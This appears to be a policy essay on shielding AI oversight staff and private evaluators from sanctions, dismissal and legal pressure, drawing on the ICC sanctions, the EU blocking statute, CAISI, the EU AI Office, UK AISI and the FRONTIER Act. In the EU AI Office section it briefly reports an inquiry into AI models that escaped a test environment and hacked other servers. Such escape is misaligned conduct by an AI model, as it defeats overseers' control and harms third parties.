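The judges say the sanctions have not changed how they do their work. Prost described the designated officials as "absolutely undeterred", and Ibáñez Carranza pointed out that she had prosecuted terrorists and drug lords in Peru. The court's record partly supports them. The United States had already designated six judges when the appeals chamber rejected Israel's appeal in December 2025. The warrants for Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, and his former defence minister were still in force in November 2026.

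That month, however, the court's judges closed the part of the Afghanistan investigation that could have covered American troops, as Washington had long wanted. The decision came five weeks after the announcement of sanctions on the whole institution. The judges cited "significant limitations" on the prosecution's ability to investigate and secure evidence, without elaborating, according to ABC News' *International Criminal Court limits Afghanistan investigation to Taliban crimes* (2026).

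The timing is suspicious, but most of the other evidence suggests an ordinary decision. That part of the investigation had been dormant since 2021, when Khan moved it down his list of priorities. The judges also closed an inquiry into a local branch of Islamic State, which Washington had no interest in protecting. They had been arguing with prosecutors for months over how to divide the case, and the prosecutors have appealed (Reuters' *Judges close part of ICC Afghanistan investigations* (2026)). Still, Khan made his 2021 decision less than six months after the first American sanctions ended. He attributed it to the difficulty of getting evidence, and nobody outside his office can tell whether the sanctions also influenced him.

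Fear would be harder to detect if it kept people from opening cases at all. Ambos wonders why so little is heard about the Netanyahu case, and whether Germany nominated no candidate in the latest election of judges because it did not want to have to defend one. The German government said it was focusing on winning a seat on the UN Security Council. These are only questions, but quiet cases and missing candidates are the right places to look for the effects of fear.

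The sanctions have made the court's work harder, including work that the US government supports. Eric Iverson, an American prosecutor investigating atrocities in Darfur, could not legally do his job while his boss, Khan, was under sanctions. Khan briefed the UN Security Council in person in January 2025 and by video in May, after he was sanctioned.

ICC judges are also a hard test of whether sanctions can intimidate people. They are senior, well known and used to threats, and they must vote openly on warrants, whereas an evaluator can quietly soften a report.

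### How the classic protections performed

The judges' secure nine-year terms helped most. The United States cannot cut them short, so the judges could go on deciding cases. Khan did lose his post in 2026, but over allegations of sexual misconduct, which he denies. But a secure term does not stop banks from closing a judge's accounts, and the sanctions can outlast it. Five of the nine designated judges are due to leave in 2027, and the sanctions on them will not end automatically when they do.

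Deciding in panels did not protect the judges, whose votes are public. Secret votes would have done little to protect the three judges who approved the arrest warrants, since all three have been sanctioned. Hiding the judges' names would have raised the same objections as the faceless courts of Colombia and Peru.

The treaty that created the ICC gives its judges immunity for official acts. That immunity does not protect them from US sanctions, because the United States never joined the treaty and a sanctions designation is neither a lawsuit nor a prosecution. Indemnification by an employer can pay for lawyers and cover some expenses, but it cannot restore a revoked visa.

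### Suing in American courts

Three of the judges sued Trump and his administration on 24 June 2026, arguing that the sanctions on them were unlawful (Reuters, *World court judges sue Trump administration over sanctions*, 2026). In November a US judge refused them interim relief, so they remain sanctioned while the case continues.

Americans who work with the court have done much better. In 2025 a federal court in New York permanently barred the government from applying the order to two American law professors who advised the prosecutors, because the order violated their freedom of speech. In October 2026 Judge Jesse Furman temporarily protected two American campaign groups, relying on that decision. He refused to strike down the whole order, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US judge bars sanctions on human rights orgs for working with ICC*. Iverson, the Darfur prosecutor, sued, then withdrew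 the case after the Treasury gave him a licence to continue his work.

Adam Keith of Human Rights First, a group involved in Iverson's case, told Justice Info that a lawsuit is easier for an American with constitutional rights at stake. US judges are also more comfortable ruling against the government when the plaintiff's work does not involve Americans or Israelis, and the licences exclude cases that do. None of this removed a sanctioned judge from the list, but a broader lawsuit may. Human Rights Watch (2026) and three other organisations sued on 11 August over the sanctions on the judges and prosecutors, Albanese and three Palestinian groups.

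These cases suggest that American courts would probably protect an AI oversight body's American collaborators sooner than its designated staff. The body should know in advance which colleagues hold American passports and have a licence application ready for them, since they could be breaking the law by continuing to work with a designated manager.

The court's 125 member states have also tried diplomacy. On 7 December 2026 they unanimously agreed to set up a contact group of up to 11 countries, including the Netherlands, to seek an end to the sanctions. They did not adopt American demands to limit the court's power over political and military leaders (Reuters' *ICC states adopt resolution for trying to mitigate or delay US sanctions* (2026)). Some member states may be more flexible in private, as several diplomats told van den Berg (2026), in *International Criminal Court meets under cloud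 of US sanctions*, that the court's jurisdiction over serving leaders of non-member states could be "clarified".

### What the EU's blocking statute would do

The EU adopted its blocking statute in 1996 in response to American sanctions on Cuba, and extended it to sanctions on Iran in 2018. *Defending Justice* (2025), a brief by Al-Haq, a Palestinian rights group that the United States later sanctioned, explains how the EU could use the statute to protect the International Criminal Court from sanctions.

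The statute applies only to foreign laws listed in its annex, so the European Commission would first have to add Executive Order 14203. It could probably do this without the agreement of every member state, although some reports say otherwise. In 2018 the Commission added the Iran sanctions through a delegated act, a type of law that takes effect unless the European Parliament or a large majority of governments objects. That took two months, so the Commission would need to act by early February to be sure that the statute applies to the order by 7 April.

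People and companies in the EU would then be forbidden to obey the order. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a dispute between Bank Melli, an Iranian bank, and Telekom Deutschland that such a ban applies even when no American authority has told the company to comply. A company may still end a contract without giving reasons. But if the evidence suggests that it did so because of the sanctions, it must prove another motive. If it cannot, a national court can reinstate the contract, unless that would do the company disproportionate harm.

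The Commission has not taken the first step, although the court asked it to. In December 2025, Ambos thought the Commission was probably afraid of provoking the United States into sanctioning the whole court. That reason for holding back became much weaker in October 2026. The chairs of five European Parliament bodies called for the statute, and so did Reboul (2026) in *The Clock Is Ticking*, urging the Commission to act before the wind-down period ends. But in November Kaja Kallas, the EU's foreign policy chief, called the statute a last resort, and the Commission gave no date, according to EconoTimes' *EU Seeks to Keep ICC Operating* (2026).

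Waiting to add the order to the annex leaves time for negotiation, but it also lets companies such as banks stop serving the court in the meantime without breaking the statute.

### Why a blocking statute may not help

The Commission can exempt a company from the statute if disobeying the foreign sanctions would seriously damage the company's interests or the EU's. An exemption leaves the sanctioned party with little protection. Clearstream, Germany's central securities depository, had blocked bonds belonging to the Munich branch of Middle East Bank, an Iranian bank on the American sanctions list. The Commission gave Clearstream permission to comply with the American sanctions in 2023 and extended the permission in 2024. The bank asked the EU's General Court to annul both decisions and lost in December 2025.

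According to Cassidy Levy Kent's *General Court of the EU Issues Blocking Statute Decision* (2025), the court held that Middle East Bank had no right to take part in the procedure or see the full decisions, because EU lawmakers had chosen not to consider the interests of sanctioned parties. The Commission had wrongly described the bank as state-owned, but the court thought this did not matter, since the bank's place on the American list was what put Clearstream at risk. The first permission was valid from February 2021, more than two years before the Commission granted it.

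A judge whose bank obtained such a permission could therefore lose her account without a hearing in either Washington or Brussels. The bank could even stop serving her first and hope for permission later. But the ruling has limits that would help her. Clearstream's permission did not cover anything that American law exempted, and a local savings bank with no American business would find it much harder to show serious damage.

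The statute's penalties are also too low. In Germany the maximum fine is €500,000. A bank that faced a €1 billion loss in the United States would rather pay that fine if it put the chance of American punishment above one in 2,000. The statute protects people engaged in international trade and movements of capital, so a bank might argue that a judge's household account falls outside it. The statute also cannot make a company in California restore her email.

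Even so, the statute could give a willing bank a legal reason to resist its cautious lawyers. It would probably work best for institutions that provide ordinary local services and have little to lose in America.

### The sanctions on a Brazilian judge

On 30 July 2025 the US Treasury also sanctioned Alexandre de Moraes, a judge on Brazil's Supreme Court who had the backing of a large state. It used a programme for human rights abusers and accused him of arbitrary detentions and suppressing free speech. De Moraes oversaw the prosecution of Jair Bolsonaro, a former president and an ally of Trump, for plotting a coup, and had ordered American social media companies to block accounts. The United States also imposed heavy tariffs on Brazil, citing the case against Bolsonaro.

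De Moraes did not back down, and in September he voted with the majority to convict Bolsonaro, who received a 27-year sentence. The US Treasury then designated de Moraes's wife and a family company.

Brazil's banks faced conflicting demands from the American and Brazilian authorities. In August another Supreme Court judge, Flávio Dino, ruled that foreign laws and orders have no automatic effect in Brazil, and bank shares fell sharply the next day. De Moraes warned that Brazilian courts could punish banks that blocked assets in the country on American orders. At least one bank cancelled a card he held on an American network but offered him one from Elo, a Brazilian network. Brazil also has its own instant payment system, Pix, so he could pay for most things in Brazil without using an American company.

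The United States lifted the sanctions on 12 December 2025, less than five months after imposing them. By then Trump and Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, were on better terms, and Washington had dropped some of the tariffs. Brazil's lower house had also just passed a bill to shorten sentences such as Bolsonaro's, and an American official welcomed it. The pressure may therefore have influenced legislators, even though it did not sway the judge.

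De Moraes's government treated his case as its own and had something to trade. The ICC judges are backed by 125 governments, but none is solely responsible for getting them off the sanctions list. An AI official at a national institute would be closer to de Moraes's position, but only if her government were willing to give up as much on her behalf.

### Preparing before anyone is on the list

In the earlier invented example, the official signed an honest report once for-cause protection and indemnification had cut her expected loss to €14,500, below her limit of €20,000. Suppose she also thinks there is a 3 percent chance that a foreign state will sanction her, which would cost her another €300,000. Her expected loss rises to €23,500, which is above her limit, so she softens the report. If preparation halves the cost of being sanctioned, her expected loss is €19,000 and she signs the honest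 report.

Most of the preparation is cheap, but it has to come first, because banks and technology companies can act within a day:

| What she may lose | What to arrange beforehand | What remains unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| Credit cards | A card on a domestic network, and some cash | Travel and many online purchases |
| Bank account | A second account at a bank with little American business | That bank may also lose its nerve |
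| Email and files | A European provider, with copies stored offline | Partners who use only American services |
| Salary | Advance pay, and a second bank for the employer | A long designation |
| Relatives' jobs and studies abroad | A hardship fund, and advice before she takes the post | A career that depends on the United States |

The ICC has made some preparations for sanctions. In September 2025 it paid salaries for the rest of the year in advance, and that autumn it began replacing Microsoft's office software with openDesk, a German alternative. Changing software takes months, so an institution that starts after sanctions are announced may not finish in time.

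A sanctioned official most needs a guaranteed bank account, because without one her employer cannot pay her. EU law already gives legal residents a right to a basic payment account, although banks can refuse one on money-laundering grounds. A government could go further and require a public bank to serve any official sanctioned because of her work.

If the United States sanctioned an evaluator, it would probably become illegal for American AI developers to give her access to their models, which would end her work on most of the world's leading systems. Her institution therefore needs a deputy who knows her files and can take over her contacts with American companies and staff. One deputy may not be enough. When ICC prosecutor Karim Khan stepped aside in May 2025, his two deputies took charge of the court's prosecutions, and the United States sanctioned both of them in August. A wider group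 of trained replacements, including someone at a partner institute in another country, would make removing any one person less useful.

Governments should also promise in advance to respond if an official is sanctioned. The response might include a formal protest within days, compensation for the official's losses and, in the EU, the immediate addition of the foreign order to the blocking statute's annex. Ambos also suggests using the EU's 2023 regulation against economic coercion, which allows trade countermeasures, although it covers only pressure that affects trade or investment. A firm promise might deter some designations by giving the foreign state more to lose, but it could also start a trade dispute that costs far more than the official's losses. The promise should therefore begin with steps that a government would be willing to take for a junior evaluator, since it will have to keep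 the promise the first time someone is sanctioned.

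## How well AI oversight bodies are protected now

Staff at CAISI, the EU AI Office and the UK's AI Security Institute have less protection than most central bankers. The table rates the three bodies on six points. "Strong" means a rule protects staff even if their own government turns against them, or the threat is small. "Partial" means the protection has a serious gap or depends on the employer's goodwill.

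| | CAISI | EU AI Office | UK AI Security Institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Weak: the Commerce Department created it without a statute | Partial: the AI Act secures the powers, but the Commission can reorganise the team | Weak: a unit of a ministry, with no statute |
| Removal of the head | Weak: no fixed term, and two directors gone in 2026 | Partial: civil service rules, with an exception for directors | Partial: employment law, but the ministry can move her |
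| Who decides | Weak: politicians and the NSA director | Strong: 27 commissioners decide on fines | Partial: it takes no binding decisions, but ministers control it |
| Attribution | Partial: it publishes nothing, but developers know the testers | Partial: it withholds junior names, but they can leak abroad | Weak: research papers usually name their authors |
| Immunity and defence | Partial: good against private suits, but the government controls it | Strong inside the EU | Partial: the ministry normally pays, mostly as a matter of policy |
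| Foreign sanctions | Fairly strong: American sanctions are not a threat, though Chinese ones are possible | Weak: Washington has already punished people over EU digital law | Partial: no known cases, but heavy reliance on American firms |

### CAISI's directors in 2026

The Commerce Department set up CAISI in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, on President Biden's instructions. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce agency, and its director serves no fixed term.

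In April 2026 the department chose Collin Burns, a former OpenAI researcher who had most recently worked at Anthropic, to run it. He lost the post within days, and accounts of how differ. According to Mitchell's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026), the department picked Chris Fall, a former Energy Department official, while Burns was still completing his new-hire paperwork. An official thanked Burns and said the department had decided to go in a different direction. MeriTalk, citing the Washington Post, reported that the administration removed Burns after the White House realised that he had worked for Anthropic.

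Anthropic was then in open conflict with the administration. It had refused to let the Pentagon use its models without restrictions, and in February the Pentagon had labelled it a "supply chain risk". The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) reports that a federal judge found the label an unconstitutional abuse of executive power. If the Post is right, Burns may have lost the job because of his former employer's quarrel with the government.

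There is also a reasonable case for keeping him out. The director of CAISI oversees tests of Anthropic's models and those of its competitors. Someone who has just left the company may own shares in it, have friends there or hope to return. Even if he were fair, competitors could doubt a result that favoured Anthropic.

The public record does not settle which explanation is right. The department's statement praised Fall's scientific leadership and did not mention a conflict of interest. The usual remedy for a conflict is to require the official to sell any shares and stay out of cases involving the former employer. Nobody has said publicly whether the department considered this. Burns had also worked for OpenAI, yet the reported objection was only to Anthropic. David Sacks, a venture capitalist, led AI policy at the White House until March, though he was not in charge of testing particular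 models.

This was not strictly personal retaliation, because Burns had not yet made any finding to be punished for. It could still deter others, because any specialist who has worked for a company in dispute with the government now has reason to doubt that a CAISI job would last. A rule requiring the department to give written reasons when it ends an appointment would have imposed little burden and resolved much of the argument.

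Fall resigned in July after about three months. The department confirmed his departure without giving a reason, and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became acting head. In June, the government had barred foreigners from using Anthropic's newest models, but that decision came from politicians. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* reported that Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, signed the letter, and that Amazon had taken its concerns about the models to Scott Bessent, the Treasury Secretary. Fall held technical meetings in Washington. According to Mitchell's *SCOOP* (2026), Anthropic later said that CAISI's researchers had tested its safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong".

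No public evidence suggests that Fall's departure was retaliation for a finding that helped a company the administration distrusted. The department itself lifted the restrictions, and people leave frustrating jobs for many ordinary reasons.

### The halt to CAISI's publications

In June 2026 the White House reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations of AI models. The centre had published a study of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model, on 1 May.

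Security is a plausible reason for withholding some results, because a public ranking of models by hacking skill could help criminals choose one. Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June, moved tests of hacking ability into a classified process and let the NSA director decide when to share the results with developers and researchers. But security does not explain a complete halt, because CAISI had also published security flaws in DeepSeek's models so that American companies could avoid them. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, made roughly this argument in a letter that month (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). He welcomed the NSA's role but asked the White House to let CAISI publish its research as far as possible.

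Members of Congress began asking in August why the reports had stopped, according to an Associated Press (AP) story carried by ABC News. The White House did not respond to the AP's specific questions about the centre.

The halt was aimed at an institution, so it was not personal retaliation either, but it removed a protection for evaluators. If CAISI must publish its results, a manager who wants a softer report risks outsiders noticing the error. If the report stays secret, the evaluator may be the only person who knows what changed, and she can prove it only by leaking.

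In the latest public account, from November, CAISI still had no permanent head and was not publishing. The Associated Press also reported a dispute over staff reporting informally to the White House. Critics worry that officials could alter or mute the centre's findings to please the technology industry. Others think the arrangement could bring the centre more attention and perhaps more money. They may be right, but a larger centre could still be less independent. Trump has also created a Super Intelligence Force to lead AI policy, but it has no statutory authority, according to Stan's *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (2026).

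CAISI's staff have better protection against outsiders than against their own government. If a developer sued one of them, the Westfall Act would normally make the United States the defendant instead. Sanctions are a smaller worry for them than for their counterparts in Europe. China could retaliate over the DeepSeek reports, but this would do little harm to an American with no property, relatives or business in China, though it could matter a great deal to a colleague whose parents live there.

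### The EU AI Office inside the Commission

Legally, the AI Office's powers belong to the Commission, which set up the Office in 2024 within its department for digital policy. The Commission must have someone do the Office's work, but it could split or move the Office without changing the AI Act, so the law protects the team much less than the work.

The Office's staff prepare a case using the powers that took effect in August, but the Commission imposes any fine. Formally, a fine needs the support of a majority of the 27 commissioners, and the EU treaties forbid them to take instructions from governments. This helps protect the staff, because intimidating one official cannot stop a fine that the commissioners want. An intimidated official can still weaken the case by softening the technical evidence. The evaluation unit has only about 36 people, as Stan reported, so a developer could probably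 guess who wrote the evidence.

The Commission can dismiss ordinary EU officials only through procedures for misconduct or incompetence. But the head of the AI Office is a director, and the EU's Staff Regulations allow the Commission to retire directors "in the interests of the service" without alleging that they did anything wrong. The Commission can also transfer officials to other work. Many of the Office's technical specialists are on temporary contracts, which the Commission can allow to expire.

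The EU must assist threatened staff and their families under Article 24 of the Staff Regulations, which also applies to temporary and contract staff. Officials normally have to request help, and the EU's courts give the institution considerable freedom in how it provides it. It is uncertain whether Article 24 covers losses from a visa ban or sanctions, because a foreign government may be acting lawfully under its own rules. The Commission could remove the doubt by promising in advance to treat such measures as attacks on staff. Staff immunity from legal proceedings does not help in these cases because it applies only inside the EU.

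The Office's first big investigation is also legally difficult. Euronews reported that the inquiry into OpenAI and Anthropic raises the question of whether the AI Act covers models that escape from a test environment. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* traces part of the problem to the Act's definition of the "serious incidents" that developers must report, which was written for finished AI systems. Hacking another company's servers qualifies only if it counts as serious harm to property, and "property" seems to mean physical objects. The Commission's guidelines add serious cybersecurity breaches, but the guidelines do not bind the courts.

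This kind of uncertainty makes it easier for critics to accuse individual officials of exceeding their powers, even if the officials acted in good faith. Before opening such a case, the Office should get a written opinion from the Commission's lawyers and keep it on file. LawAI notes that the Act allows EU regulators to pass incident information to their American counterparts. Because the House committee has published Commission emails, the Office should remove staff names before sharing any evidence.

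### The scientific panel and national authorities

The AI Act also created a scientific panel of up to 60 independent experts, who can warn the Office about a dangerous model. They may not take instructions from anyone, but their position is much weaker than the staff's. They serve two-year terms, and because the Commission appoints them and decides whether to renew them, they have a reason to please it.

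Panel members must publish a declaration of their interests, so anyone who wants to punish them can find their names. Publication is justified because the public needs to know if an expert has worked for a developer, and the EU's Court of Justice gave similar reasons for disclosure in *ClientEarth*. But the experts are not EU staff, so Article 24 does not automatically cover them, and the EU's immunity probably does not either. An American visa ban could also harm a computer scientist more than most officials in Brussels. The Commission could promise legal help and compensation in each expert's contract.

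National authorities enforce most of the EU AI Act's rules on AI systems, as distinct from general-purpose models. The Act requires them to act independently and impartially, but it does not set a minimum term for their heads or limit the reasons for dismissing them. By contrast, EU data protection law guarantees members of a data protection authority at least four years in office and allows their dismissal only for serious misconduct or if they no longer meet the conditions for the job. A national AI supervisor may therefore be much better protected in a country that gave the work to its data protection authority than in one that gave it to a ministry.

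### What it means for the UK institute to have no statute

No Act of Parliament sets out the UK institute's purpose, powers or budget. Ministers run it under the government's general powers. In February 2025 they changed its name from the AI Safety Institute to the AI Security Institute and narrowed its focus without having to ask Parliament. They could merge it with another team or close it in the same way. They would need new legislation to close Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator.

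The institute is legally part of its department, so a company with a complaint about a test would normally take the department to court, and a minister would answer for the test in Parliament. That protects junior staff from having to defend their work in public. But the minister can also block a report's publication, and no law requires him to explain why.

The institute's employees have the general protections of the British civil service. A 2010 law requires a code of conduct based on honesty, objectivity and impartiality. An evaluator whose manager told her to leave out an inconvenient result could complain to the independent Civil Service Commission, which can only recommend a remedy. An employee who is unfairly dismissed can go to an employment tribunal, which usually awards money and rarely reinstates her. Departments normally pay to defend staff who acted in good faith, but this support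 is mostly a matter of policy, so a hostile minister could withdraw it more easily than a legal right.

Because the institute cannot fine a developer or ban a model, companies have less reason to attack its staff. In September the United States asked developers to hold back new models, which shows that a foreign government can weaken the institute without targeting its staff. If the United States did sanction an evaluator, Britain could use its version of the EU's blocking statute, which it kept after Brexit, but that version has the same limitations.

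In November 2024 Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, said a planned AI bill would make the institute an arm's-length body. Two years later it is still part of the ministry. A short statute could guarantee its existence, give its director a single fixed term and require it to publish its findings. Developers might then be more cautious about giving it early access to their models, since they now cooperate voluntarily and know that ministers want to keep them happy.

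### The FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft

The main AI bill before the US Congress is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July. LegiScan's *US HB9925* listed it as pending in committee. It will lapse if it does not pass before the new Congress meets in January 2027, though its sponsors could reintroduce it.

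An earlier version of the bill would have given CAISI a basis in law, according to Cybersecurity Dive. The version that Obernolte and Trahan introduced would instead create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would write the rules and license private evaluators. The largest developers would have to hire one of these evaluators to assess them at least every six months. The Commerce Secretary could suspend a model that posed an imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage.

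In October Politico published a rival draft that Anthropic had been showing to lawmakers. It uses similar thresholds for harm but differs on who may evaluate models and who can stop them:

| | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Who may act as an evaluator | Organisations that the Under Secretary has licensed | Organisations that register and certify themselves |
| Deadline for reporting an imminent danger | 72 hours | 72 hours |
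| Who can block a model | The Commerce Secretary, with court review later | A federal court, at Commerce's request |
| Can Commerce set standards for evaluators? | Yes | No |
| State laws on frontier AI | Overrides many of them | Overrides many of them, and stops states from suspending a model over catastrophic risk |

Anthropic's draft bill would let a developer pay its own evaluator as long as the payment did not depend on the results, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). The developer could still choose a different evaluator next time. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, quoted in Hashim's *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (2026), predicted that evaluators would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point." An honest evaluator could then lose its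 clients without anyone openly retaliating.

Licensing would reduce that danger, because the Under Secretary could refuse organisations that lack independence or skill. It would also give the government a way to punish evaluators. The Under Secretary could revoke a licence on the ground that new technology had made the evaluator's methods obsolete, which is easy to allege in a field that changes every few months. The bill provides for expert panels to advise on licences but does not require the Under Secretary to follow their advice.

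The FRONTIER Act would also give licensed evaluators immunity, mainly for failing to spot dangers. If a model they had assessed caused a catastrophe, victims could sue them only for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct. The immunity provision does not mention lawsuits by developers over critical reports, so evaluators would be better protected if they missed a danger than if they found one.

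The bill exposes evaluators' names as well. A lead partner must sign each assessment, and the developer must send that person's name, address and telephone number to the Under Secretary. The developer also prepares the public copy of the report and can choose whether to remove personal information from it, so the evaluator's privacy would depend on a company that the report may have criticised.

Anthropic said it would revise its draft AI safety bill after safety advocates criticized it, as Stanciuc reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). Hashim reported that the promised changes mainly concern the part on state laws. He also said the draft's provisions on company security and on models that escape control are better than those in the FRONTIER Act.

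### What a new US agency could have after Slaughter

Congress could create an AI commission that looks independent, but after *Trump v. Slaughter* the president could fire its members at will if it had powers like the FTC's. The FRONTIER Act does not try to avoid this problem. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* criticizes the Act for introducing the Under Secretary in its list of definitions, with no fixed term, no rule on removal and no requirement for Senate approval.

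Requiring Senate approval for the appointment would be a simple improvement, and *Slaughter* does not forbid it. A president who needed the Senate to confirm a successor might hesitate to fire the current official, as the fight over Jerome Powell's successor showed. The law would also have to limit how long an acting official could fill the post, or the president could avoid the Senate.

For-cause protection may still be possible for lower-ranking officials, since the Supreme Court has allowed it for some who had narrow duties and no power to make policy. A chief evaluator might qualify if they only ran tests and reported the results, and the Commerce Secretary decided how to respond. This is uncertain after *Slaughter*, and most testers would still depend on ordinary civil service rules. Congress could strengthen those rules by stating in law that testing jobs are not policy-making posts,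 so that a president could not reclassify them.

Requiring a court to approve orders would give the final decision to a judge, whom the president cannot fire. Because no official could block a model alone, a company or politician would have less to gain by threatening one. Anthropic's draft takes this approach but makes approval very hard for the government to get. According to Hashim, the court would give no deference to Commerce or the evaluators, and would have to consider how blocking a model would harm its developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the draft does not require the court to consider the harm from leaving the model available. A better version would make the court weigh both harms and decide within days.

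Publication duties are legally safer than limits on dismissal because they leave the president's power to dismiss people intact. The FRONTIER Act requires the Commerce Secretary to give written reasons for a final order, publish it and send Congress a copy within three days. But if testers find a serious danger and the Secretary issues no order, the public may never hear of it. The Secretary must prepare a technical assessment only where Commerce has already published its testing methods, so a Secretary could avoid this duty by not publishing any. Congress could close both gaps by requiring the chief evaluator to publish a summary of every test within a fixed time, with secret details removed.

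State officials are more independent of the president, who cannot fire them. CSIS's *Illinois Mandates Third-Party Audits of Frontier Labs* discusses an Illinois law that already requires outside audits, and LawAI has proposed giving California's emergency services office power to investigate AI incidents. A governor could still retaliate against state officials, but would have different interests from the president's. Both bills would override much of this state work. The FRONTIER Act would still let state attorneys general receive reports and sue developers, but a state's case would have to wait if the federal Attorney General sued over the same violations. A federal government that wanted to protect a developer could therefore delay a strong state case by filing a weak one of its own.

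The White House may prefer to leave AI oversight to industry. Under its plan, the Director of National Intelligence may allow leading companies to set up their own body for safety and security standards (Daws, *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*, 2026). Those companies could probably fire the staff who judge them, though the president could not do so directly.

### Could a protected regulator punish companies?

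The strongest reason to be wary of protecting AI regulators is that they might retaliate too, and a regulator whom nobody could remove could do so for years. In *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI* (2026), Londoño argues that an agency with power over releases would probably punish companies that politicians dislike. He thinks the danger is especially high for AI because its products can be used to create speech.

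The recent American cases only partly support this worry. Anthropic was the target of both the Pentagon's "supply chain risk" label and the June restrictions, and the officials responsible in each case were political appointees whom the president could dismiss at any time. This did not prevent them from singling out one company, and may have made it more likely if they wanted to please a president who was angry with the company. Londoño himself considers the informal process in June worse than a formal licensing system because it had no public standards or clear way to appeal.

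The danger from a hostile regulator depends more on what they can do alone than on how hard they are to fire. An evaluator with a secure job who can only publish test results has little power to harm a company, because the company can check the results and respond. An official who can take a product off the market needs much tighter limits. Fear of selective enforcement seems to have shaped Anthropic's draft. Hashim quotes the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, who thinks the company worries more about the government enforcing rules against it than about weak enforcement against everyone.

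The FRONTIER Act contains some useful limits. Federal officials, including the president, could restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk only through the Act, and a developer could sue over any attempt to go around it. The sponsors' *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Representative Trahan, 2026) describes this limit as applying only to restrictions made on those grounds, so the government could still cite another reason, such as export control or a military contract.

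The bill also has a loophole in its provisional orders, which the Commerce Secretary could issue on a preliminary view of the risk to keep a model off the market for up to 45 days. The developer could ask the Commerce Department for a hearing, but it could not go to court until the Secretary issued a final order, unless it challenged the law itself as unconstitutional. A Secretary who wanted to hurt a company could block its launch for six weeks, then let the order expire without ever having to defend it before a judge. Allowing a court to review a provisional order within ten days, while the order stayed in force, would prevent this without making it harder to stop a dangerous model quickly.

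## Protecting evaluators outside government

METR, Apollo Research and SecureBio all test frontier models, but they are not part of any government, so their staff have almost none of the protections that officials have. A private evaluator has no fixed term, and a developer can end her organisation's contract or let it lapse. The immunity that many countries give officials for good-faith acts doesn't apply to her unless a regulator has hired her. If a foreign state bars her from entry, as the United States did to four leaders of non-profit groups in December 2025, no government has to take up her case. The developer whose model she tests may also decide what she can see, what it pays her and what she can publish.

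### OpenAI's subpoenas to its critics

The best-known case of legal pressure in this field involves advocates, not evaluators. In August 2025 a sheriff's deputy delivered a subpoena from OpenAI to Nathan Calvin at home as he and his wife sat down to dinner. Calvin was general counsel of Encode, a policy group with three full-time staff. Encode had criticised OpenAI's plan to become a for-profit company and had worked on SB 53, California's AI safety law, which legislators were still debating. *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California's AI safety law* (Goldman, 2025) reported that OpenAI also subpoenaed Encode and asked for all of Calvin's private communications about the bill.

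Tyler Johnston, who founded the watchdog group The Midas Project, had a similar visit in Oklahoma. He said OpenAI had in effect asked for a list of every journalist, congressional office, former employee and member of the public his group had spoken to about the restructuring. NBC News later counted at least seven nonprofits that had received subpoenas.

OpenAI said it was investigating links to Elon Musk, who was suing the company for abandoning its nonprofit mission. Encode had filed a brief supporting some of Musk's arguments. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said the company wanted to know whether Encode was working with anyone who had a competing commercial interest. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas*, he also said that delivery by a sheriff was standard procedure and that OpenAI had not opposed SB 53. Calvin and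 Johnston both said Musk did not fund them.

The breadth of OpenAI's demands makes retaliation a fair inference, even if Kwon's account explains part of them. OpenAI could reasonably ask whether Musk was funding the groups that supported him in court, but a few questions about money would have settled that, and Calvin's messages about a state bill had no obvious bearing on Musk's lawsuit. Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, wrote that "this doesn't seem great" and that he might be risking his career by saying so.

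Encode refused to hand over any documents, and by October 2025 OpenAI had not replied. A company must ask a judge to enforce a subpoena if the recipient objects, so no judge had yet needed to decide whether OpenAI was entitled to Encode's documents. Calvin said a magistrate judge had criticised more generally how OpenAI gathered evidence for the Musk case. Encode kept its documents, but Calvin called the episode the "most stressful period of my professional life", and it produced no ruling that might deter other companies from sending similar subpoenas.

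An evaluator that only publishes test results gives a company fewer excuses to connect it with a lawsuit than the advocacy group Encode did, which had campaigned for a bill and taken a side in court. But a developer would be more interested in an evaluator's files than in an advocate's, because they may contain unpublished results on competitors' models, letters from government testers and messages from the developer's own employees. An evaluator should store the names of its sources separately from its test records. It should also have a lawyer ready, because American rules normally allow only about two weeks to object to a subpoena.

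### Three lawsuits over independent research

In July 2023 X Corp, Musk's social media company, sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, the group run by Imran Ahmed, after it published research on hate speech on the platform. X claimed that the group had broken X's terms of service by collecting posts automatically, and had used another customer's login to reach data in a monitoring tool. It did not sue for libel, which would have made the truth of the research the main issue. X sought tens of millions of dollars for lost advertising. In March 2024 Judge Charles Breyer dismissed the case, which he said was "about punishing the Defendants for their speech". X appealed.

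AI developers could bring the same kind of claim more easily. Their terms of service commonly forbid users to bypass a model's safeguards, which is often what a safety test tries to do. An evaluator can therefore breach a contract in producing an accurate report.

Ahmed also had to sue the US government to avoid detention after the December 2025 visa bans. A federal court in New York granted him an emergency order without deciding whether Secretary of State Marco Rubio had lawfully found him deportable.

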